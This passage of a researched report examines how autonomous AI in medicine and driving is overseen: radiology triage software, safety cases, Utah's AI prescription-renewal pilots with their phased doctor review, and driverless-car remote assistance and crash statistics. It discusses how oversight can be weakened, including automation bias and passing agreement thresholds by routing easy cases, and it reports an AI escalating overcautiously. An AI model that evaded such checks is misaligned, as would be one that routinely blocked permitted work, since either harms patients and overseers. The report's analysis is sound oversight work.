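| Patients in East Kent, England | 390 of 993 | 3, or 1 in 130 | 0.6% |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 936,252 of 1,309,443 | 749, or 1 in 1,250 | 3.8% |
| General population in India | 1,010,825 of 1,012,851 | 1,011, or 1 in 1,000 | 33.3% |

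The maker of the Indian software could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of the images it cleared were normal, although it missed a third of the abnormal ones. Few people in that group had anything wrong, so almost any image was likely to be normal. The Danish software missed less than 1% of abnormal images, but so many of the patients were ill that one in 13 of its "normal" reports was wrong. A hospital needs to know both the share of abnormal images missed and the share of "normal" reports that are wrong, measured in patients like its own.

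In their review, Vasilev and colleagues conclude that software that clears normal images without a radiologist is ready for clinical practice. Their main evidence from live use is Vasilev's own Russian study of 575,549 images, in which they report that the software had 99.9% sensitivity and no false alarms. But they list 45% of those images as abnormal, while they put the usual figure at 1% to 20%. They may have counted every image that the software passed to a radiologist as abnormal, which would inflate its sensitivity. The software missed 290 abnormalities among the roughly 315,000 images it cleared, and this figure is more informative than the reported sensitivity if the researchers found every miss.

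The Danish study tested ChestLink, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. In 2022 ChestLink became the first fully autonomous medical imaging product with a European CE mark. MedImaging International (2022) reported that it had first run under supervision for more than a year, on over 500,000 X-rays. It still can't work alone in Britain because the rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report, as Nash and colleagues explain. In the United States, the FDA has given priority status to software that interprets chest X-rays, but *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes tools that draft reports for a radiologist to review.

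Breast screening has now gone beyond the Swedish trial in which a person still read every mammogram. In September 2026 the German company Vara announced a CE mark for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The main published study behind it covered 463,094 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without. But The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that radiologists in that study still read the images and chose when to use the AI. The study is good evidence for AI as an assistant, but it didn't test AI reporting mammograms without a radiologist.

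### Making the safety case

No single trial can settle all of this, which is why engineers in dangerous industries write safety cases. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For a hospital that wants software to sign off normal chest X-rays, the main claim might be that no more patients will come to serious harm than under the present arrangement. Part of the argument could look like this:

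| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The software rarely clears an abnormal image | A test on the hospital's own past X-rays | Frequent misses in one group of patients |
| It handles only suitable images | Tests with images from outside its operating domain | It reports on a child or a recent surgical patient |
| Doctors can catch a wrong report | A way to request a radiologist's reading | Doctors hardly ever use it |
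| The hospital will notice a decline | Radiologists re-read a random sample | The sample is too small to detect one |

Setting out the argument like this lets outsiders challenge its weakest part. It also lets the hospital combine different kinds of evidence, which the 3/n rule can't do. The danger is that the people writing the argument already believe the system is safe. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recently completed safety case. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case was full of errors and that its writers had already assumed the aircraft was safe. Someone independent therefore needs the time to examine a safety case and the authority to reject it.

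Claims about a system are easier to support when its operating domain is narrow. The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Vara's approval covers organised screening but not women with symptoms. "Normal" is harder to define, and chest X-rays have no agreed definition of it. Nash and colleagues also give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Such a patient could come to harm even if the software read the X-ray correctly.

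### Silent trials, staged release and updates

A hospital can first run the software silently, recording its decisions without acting on them. Oxipit, which developed ChestLink, says it starts each deployment by analysing the customer's past X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth. A silent trial puts no patient at risk and tests the software on local equipment and patients, but it can't show how doctors will behave once they rely on the software. Silent trials also work less well for insulin dosing, because each dose changes the glucose readings that determine the next one.

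In a staged release, the software then acts for a few patients or sites, and its use expands only if the results meet limits set in advance. The size of each stage should depend on the harm rate it is meant to rule out. A stage of 100 patients can be useful for finding practical problems, but it doesn't prove that rare harms don't happen.

Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that regulators leave too much to be checked after devices are cleared. The FDA has cleared 96% of AI-enabled devices on the grounds that they are substantially equivalent to something already on sale, and it increasingly relies on later monitoring to find problems. Kim doubts that this monitoring is good enough. The objection is fair, but rare harms are unlikely to appear in any affordable trial, so some of the evidence has to come from use.

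Withdrawing review also removes a source of evidence. Radiology departments normally find mistakes by comparing one reader's report with another's, and Nash and colleagues note that this is no longer possible once radiologists stop reading the images. Vara's monitoring system tracks equipment, daily performance and cancer detection at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures move outside set limits. That should catch a faulty scanner quickly, but a rise in missed cancers would take longer to detect because many of the women affected won't be diagnosed until they develop symptoms or have their next screening.

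Updates create a further problem, because a system's safety record applies only to the version that produced it. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, lists several ways in which performance can decline after release. The patient population may change, a manufacturer may lose track of which version is running, or another company may alter a general-purpose model on which the device depends. The draft, which isn't binding, recommends that manufacturers track model versions and training data and monitor performance in use. It also says that autonomous models may need more than it covers.

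Some changes to a system call for a new trial. When the maker of IDx-DR adapted its system to a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two, it ran a new study at eight primary care sites, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. For smaller updates, a hospital could run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have experts examine every decision that changed. If 200 of 30,000 decisions changed, the experts could check those 200 in a few days. This would not show how the new version performs on kinds of patient missing from the stored cases.

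### Should a good record earn more autonomy?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Under its principle on human oversight, developers and deployers should relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The remaining checks should depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is.

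Hospitals already reduce their supervision of junior doctors as evidence of their competence builds up. Requiring a person to approve every decision can make the approvals worthless, because reviewers lose vigilance. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more of an agent's actions automatically but also interrupt it more often. These users may be focusing their attention where it is useful, though the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

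The main objection to relying on a track record is that past reliability is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in new conditions or how often it will cause rare disasters. An agent that has handled 10,000 routine prescription renewals correctly may never have processed one for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Even if all 10,000 cases were relevant, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. And if the record consists of reviewers agreeing with the agent, some of that agreement may reflect automation bias.

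A junior doctor's record has some of the same gaps, but the doctor has also passed broad examinations and won't change overnight, as software can with an update. Supporters of graduated autonomy can answer much of the objection by extending autonomy one type of decision at a time and restoring review after a major update or a change in patients. Rare disasters would still be possible, and even thousands of uneventful cases don't rule them out. For an action that could kill someone and can't be undone, a fixed limit offers more protection than such a record, for example a maximum dose that the software cannot exceed.

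## How is AI prescribing in Utah supervised?

In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. Doctors approve every renewal at first and are expected to check fewer as the system proves reliable. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewals.

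Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises the pilot with the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors. The office can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time to learn whether the rule should change, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In this case, the division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals, which normally requires a licensed professional. The state can't waive federal law.

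### One request, step by step

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has run out of refills for amlodipine, a common blood pressure tablet, and can't see a doctor for three weeks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025 though still titled a draft, describes what happens when she turns to Doctronic.

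1. Doctronic tells her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside company.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the details and checks that the name matches hers. If it can't, it declines the request and gives her an email address for technical support.
3. Doctronic looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed prescriptions. If she has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.
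4. The AI asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests she should have had.
5. The AI compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor because it is complicated, contradictory or worrying.
6. In the first phase, a doctor reviews the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In later phases it goes straight there. The pharmacist can see that it came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

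She can also ask for a doctor at any point.

The photograph and the dispensing record give the system some evidence that doesn't depend on her memory, but the medical questions rely almost entirely on what she knows and chooses to report. If her kidneys have got worse since her last blood test and nobody has told her, she can't tell the AI. Her own doctor might know, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert patients' doctors to renewals. Doctronic does send the information to Surescripts, where the doctor can find it.

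Every prescription carries a doctor's name, but a doctor has not always reviewed the case, and after the first phase the named doctor may never have heard of the patient. The office counts a refill as signed and approved if a doctor approved it directly or if the AI followed a protocol that doctors had set. The division has also agreed not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals they left to the AI, provided they had no direct contact with the patient.

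### What the system can renew

Doctronic's list of drugs it can renew covered 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Other counts differ by one or two, and the state has since removed some drugs. The list includes allergy tablets, contraceptives, antidepressants, and drugs for diabetes and heart disease. The system can't renew controlled substances, start a new treatment or change a dose. Patients must also see a clinician, in person or by video, after a limited number of refills.

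These rules keep the AI's task narrow, but the possible harm still varies greatly between drugs. The signed list includes both melatonin, a sleep aid, and apixaban, which prevents blood clots. A bad decision about melatonin will rarely matter much. But renewing apixaban for someone who has started bleeding internally could kill them, as could wrongly refusing it to someone at high risk of a stroke.

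### The phases, and where the pilot is now

The signed agreement has three phases. The state has since changed how the system gets out of the first one.

| Phase | Signed agreement | Change listed by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients | Each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions |
| 2 | Doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone out | None |
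| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | None |

A move to phase two also needs the office's approval. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, how often the AI approves requests and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any of these.

Counting each group of drugs separately is an improvement, because under the original rule the system could have qualified to renew blood thinners mainly on its record with allergy tablets. The groups may still be too broad. The signed list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, so if the state uses those classes, a good record with aspirin could count towards less supervision of apixaban. Even a clean record over 250 cases would be compatible with serious harm in about one case in 80.

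The count has also changed from patients to prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many users come back for a second or third medicine. This means 250 prescriptions could be for far fewer than 250 people, which would make the evidence less varied.

Fierce Healthcare also describes phase two differently, with the company checking only 10% of cases. That conflicts with both the signed agreement and a letter the state sent in April 2026, in which clinicians still review phase two prescriptions soon after they go out, and sampling begins in phase three. The office's list of contract changes doesn't include a cut to phase two reviews, so full retrospective review is probably still required.

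Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one, and the office's October FAQ doesn't mention any group of medicines moving past it. In July, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, though the agreement allows renewals without a doctor in later phases. That month, however, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described Utah as the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor.

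It is unclear whether the pilot is still running. The agreement was for 12 months, and the last party signed it on 24 October 2025. Doctronic could ask for an extension of up to a year, which the office had to grant or refuse before the term ended. In late October 2026, the office still gave the term as October 2025 to October 2026 and said it would have to decide on any continuation. It had not listed an extension among the changes to the contract. Without an extension, the relief ends and the ordinary rules apply again.

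### The first results

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video appointments, co-written by the company's two founders. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months.

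In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months of renewals. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9% the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then looked at the case. Counting approval by either doctor, the figure rose to 97%. Of the escalated cases, doctors considered 69% appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that comes to roughly:

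| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal; only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal; neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated, appropriately | 19 |
| AI escalated, too cautiously | 9 |

If renewals hadn't needed approval beforehand, about six in every 100 requests would have gone to the pharmacy even though the first doctor wanted more information. These renewals wouldn't necessarily have harmed patients, because a doctor may ask for a blood test that turns out to be normal.

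The 97% agreement rate was measured in a way that favors the AI. The second doctor saw only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. Both doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If the AI missed a recent hospital stay, a doctor could agree with its recommendation and be wrong for the same reason.

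The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This makes the 9% less worrying, because some of it may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. But agreement is a crude measure of safety, because it counts a dangerous approval the same as a harmless difference of opinion.

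Doctronic therefore also graded its disagreements by risk. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that none of them was rated above "minor-to-moderate" and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users.

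The lack of reported incidents is reassuring but weak evidence about the AI, because doctors were approving everything it recommended. Some harms might also go unreported. A hospital treating a patient for a bleed may not know that an AI system handled the last prescription renewal, and the patient may not connect the bleed to the renewal. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. It had planned to measure most benefits in later phases, after establishing safety.

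In a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state calls overcautious escalation "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who are waiting unnecessarily, but the old agreement rate wouldn't cover the borderline cases that the tuned system newly approved. The office says it writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. That seems unlikely to be entirely true, since every escalation takes up a doctor's time.

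### The medical board asks the state to stop

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued on medical grounds that a refill is also a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects or new interactions, and that without these checks patients might stay on outdated or poor treatment for months or years.

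The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. Officials said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and prompted many changes. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board's role is advisory.

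The state's answer is fairly strong for phase one, because suspension would remove little risk if doctors are checking properly. But the board was also worried about renewals without a doctor's assessment, which the later phases are meant to allow, and the presence of doctors in phase one can't justify removing them in phase two. The state's promise that the AI will ask the same questions as a doctor is a partial answer, because the AI can only continue a treatment or escalate the case. A patient whose blood pressure tablets work moderately well might keep getting renewals when a doctor would have tried a better drug, though the required visits to a clinician limit how long that can go on.

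The two sides have since set up a working group, and the office now brings new proposals to it before approving them. This addresses the complaint about consultation better than the complaint about medicine.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there was independent evidence that they were safe. It objected that agreement rates alone can't show that the system is safe to use without a doctor. It wanted to know whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or does worse for historically underserved groups. It also warned of automation bias.

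Automation bias would inflate the agreement rate. During phase one, the state could check for this bias without putting patients at risk, either by using invented cases or by having some doctors decide before they see the AI's recommendation. The college's demand for evidence from real-world use is harder to meet in full before autonomy begins, because nobody can observe how patients and pharmacists behave without prior review until that review ends.

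TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar on the state's advisory group, warns of "scope creep" in the longer term. This happens when a company makes large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, which it left off the first list for safety reasons.

### Missing records and riskier drugs

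Critics also objected that Doctronic could renew a prescription without seeing the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) explains that a dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but won't reliably show failing kidneys, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug that the pharmacy still lists as active.

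The office's main defence was that ordinary refills are often made with no more information. Doctors covering for colleagues may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they don't have. Most states, including Utah, let pharmacists give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Requiring full records would hold AI to a standard that many human prescribers don't meet.

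The comparison with ordinary practice is reasonable, but some of these examples are much closer to Doctronic than others. A Utah pharmacist can, as a stopgap, give 30 days' supply or repeat the last quantity, while Doctronic can renew for up to 90 days, more than once. A doctor covering for a colleague might not open the patient's record, but can usually check it if something looks odd. The office admitted that precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, so it hasn't shown how often the ordinary process goes wrong.

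The memorandum also concedes that past records matter most in long-term illness. An emergency doctor without records can at least examine the patient, while an AI system that exchanges text messages can't. The office relied on the drug list to make up for this, arguing that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the signed list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose use doctors routinely monitor with blood tests, and the same memorandum proposes new laboratory requirements for drugs still on the list.

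Access is a better argument for AI renewals. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, according to a figure the office cites, and many of them would have no records for Doctronic to retrieve. Without an AI renewal, someone with no provider may run out of medicine, while a patient with a regular doctor may wait a few days for someone who knows their history.

The office also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, and even that 30% includes people who can't afford the drug.

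The office considered making records or a video appointment compulsory, recommending them, or leaving things alone, and chose to recommend them. On a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would have to suggest either sharing their records or having a free video appointment. Patients could refuse both, but Doctronic would have to record why. For several riskier drugs the office proposed firmer rules:

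| Medicine | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heart rhythms | Remove it from the list, with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, possible strokes, new medicines and surgery, and escalate after any "yes"; require current laboratory results, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and reviews twice a year |
| Steroids such as prednisone | Never renew a short course automatically; for long-term use, require a doctor's visit at 60 days and then every three months |
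| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

In effect, a patient could still decline to share records for an allergy tablet, but couldn't get apixaban without recent test results. Deciding drug by drug makes more sense than a single rule, and it addresses much of the critics' case. The office has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list, and the state told the medical board that it had improved the record requirements and clarified the process for certain drugs. The memorandum also told Doctronic to drop terms that disclaimed liability for malpractice.

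### Psychiatric refills and acne prescriptions

Utah has approved other companies on different terms. Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, uses AI to renew prescriptions for stable patients with conditions such as depression and anxiety. Nolla Health's AI diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The table's stages for Nolla come from *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

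| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether to continue a drug | Whether to continue a psychiatric drug | Whether the patient has treatable acne, and what to prescribe |
| Approval beforehand | 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | First 250 requests | First stage, 100 patients |
| Full review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Second stage, 500 patients |
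| Later sampling | Monthly | Monthly | Weekly |
| Agreement required | No figure in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |

Legion's system can't renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* lists suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania and pregnancy as reasons to pass a patient to a clinician at once. But people becoming manic often don't realise it, and may answer the system's questions confidently and wrongly. A psychiatrist talking to them might notice how fast they were speaking.

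The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two renewal pilots gives Legion's pass marks: at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results would have failed the first test, even with the second doctor's approvals included. A clear pass mark makes it harder for an office or company to justify moving on too soon. But if doctors disagree with each other as often as Utah's slides imply, 98% may be more agreement than two careful doctors would reach. A company could then pass by sending the AI only very easy cases, or by using reviewers who tend to go along with it. The reviewers therefore need some independent check as well.

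Nolla's AI has more authority than the other two but prescribes less dangerous drugs. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and not tablets, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. According to Nolla, the AI chooses from approved treatment pathways using photographs and structured answers, and clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Giving this system more authority than Doctronic's can be reasonable, because starting a skin cream for the wrong rash is usually much easier to correct than continuing a blood thinner for someone who is bleeding.

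Published accounts of Nolla's supervision differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one doctor approving each prescription in the first stage and daily reviews in the second. In its answers about pilots of this kind, the office describes approval by two independent doctors, then weekly reviews, then monthly checks of at least 10% of cases. The office also requires a record of "hundreds of cases" before the first change. 100 patients could provide that record only if many of them received several prescriptions.

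Under the rules for Nolla's kind of pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription. This rule would suit Doctronic too. Its signed agreement requires the company to report harm it learns about, but sets no deadline and doesn't automatically require doctors to resume approving prescriptions.

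## How are driverless cars supervised?

Driverless taxi companies first tested their cars with a person behind the wheel to correct mistakes, and then removed that person. Utah's prescribing pilots are working towards the same change. The largest American operator is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Nobody approves the turns Waymo's cars make or watches each journey as it happens. The safeguards that replace the driver mostly work before or after a dangerous moment.

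### What replaces the driver

The company sets the operating domain, which includes the streets, speeds and weather allowed for its cars. It can also shrink the domain, as Waymo did in 2026 when it took its cars off freeways. Level 4 requires a car that can't continue driving to reach a safe state without help, usually by pulling over.

Remote staff help when a car's software can't resolve a situation, such as an unusual road closure. They usually answer a question or suggest a route, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck that gets no answer should still stop safely, for example by pulling off the freeway.

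Companies also monitor the whole fleet. They can study a car's recordings after an incident, send new software to every car, or suspend service across a city.

The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, not how well software drives. NHTSA mostly looks for problems afterwards. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. If it finds a safety defect, the company has to recall the cars, which for a driverless fleet usually means a software update. States can also require permits, and California can suspend the ones it issues.

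### One request for help

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes one request in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, but three other cars drove past the bus.

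The Waymo then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no collision.

The car's first decision was right, but a human reversed it, and the board hasn't yet determined why. Waymo maintains that its software can reject bad advice, but when the software requests help because it can't identify a bus, it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

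In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, who questioned seven companies about their remote workers, ask whether the Austin agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images. Neither seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo allows only overseas staff to work with just a foreign licence. The data delay between a car and an American centre is typically about 0.15 seconds, which is far too short to explain the mistake, since the stop arms stayed out the whole time.

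In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Roughly half of the agents were in the Philippines, where the connection delay is about 0.25 seconds each way. China once required about one remote operator for every three cars, though it has since relaxed the rule (Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*).

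A staffing ratio means little unless we know how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Particle News reported that Waymo said its software resolves most requests before a person responds. According to The Verge, Waymo also said that exchanges with agents "typically last only seconds". That is quick enough for a car that has stopped or can safely wait.

The agents may find it hard to stay alert too, because they get only occasional questions. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

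### How often the cars crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
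| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 88 | 169 | 48% |

The counts in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published percentages. Allowing for chance, three serious crashes are consistent with a true average of up to about nine, which is still far below 58.

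To build the human benchmark, Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles driven in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet usually supplies only one of the cars, so comparing it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as it is.

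Waymo then raises the injury crash figure for human drivers because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82% with no such adjustment, so the adjustment can't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

Some of the benefit could come from Waymo's cars being newer than average. To test this, a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers of recent models. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims.

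The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found that 22% met or might have met that test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers had in the same areas. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

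Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though the sample there was small. The Waymo was empty in nearly half of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to injure. That is a real benefit, but it is not evidence of how well the software drives, and extra empty journeys could add to traffic.

Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less than the average driver doesn't make a fleet "safe". They also had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. No other company publishes comparable figures, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but this method can't show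 how often the cars crash.

### Why the rate of deaths is still unsettled

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries because it hasn't driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths to be statistically significant. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo counts that crash against its own car, although the car was not at fault.

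The IIHS data illustrate why a small number of fatal crashes is weak evidence about safety. In the areas studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would come to about six over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's cars had been in only two, the difference could still be due to chance, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time.

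Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how realistic the simulation was, and simulating past crashes can't reveal kinds of fatal mistake that human drivers don't make.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Much less is known about how Tesla supervises its cars. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides there with no employee on board. In the San Francisco area, its employees sat in the driver's seat.

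While a safety monitor is in the car, the crash record reflects the performance of both the software and the monitor. To measure how safe the software is on its own, Tesla would also have to count the crashes that the monitor prevented.

Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. It calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it, according to The Verge. Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph. Connection delay matters more when staff drive remotely, because they have to react to what the cameras show, but Tesla did not give Markey its average or worst delay.

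The safety statistics that Tesla publishes for Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars, can't substitute for data on driverless cars, because Tesla's customers must supervise the system as they drive. Senators have also questioned how Tesla counts crashes, because it includes those within five seconds of the system switching off, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey).

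### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and began its safe fallback of pulling over, dragging the woman about six metres underneath the car.

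Pulling over is safe only if the software correctly identifies what is around and under the car. A human driver would probably have got out to look. This was a single wrong decision, but every Cruise car had the same software, and the company recalled all 950.

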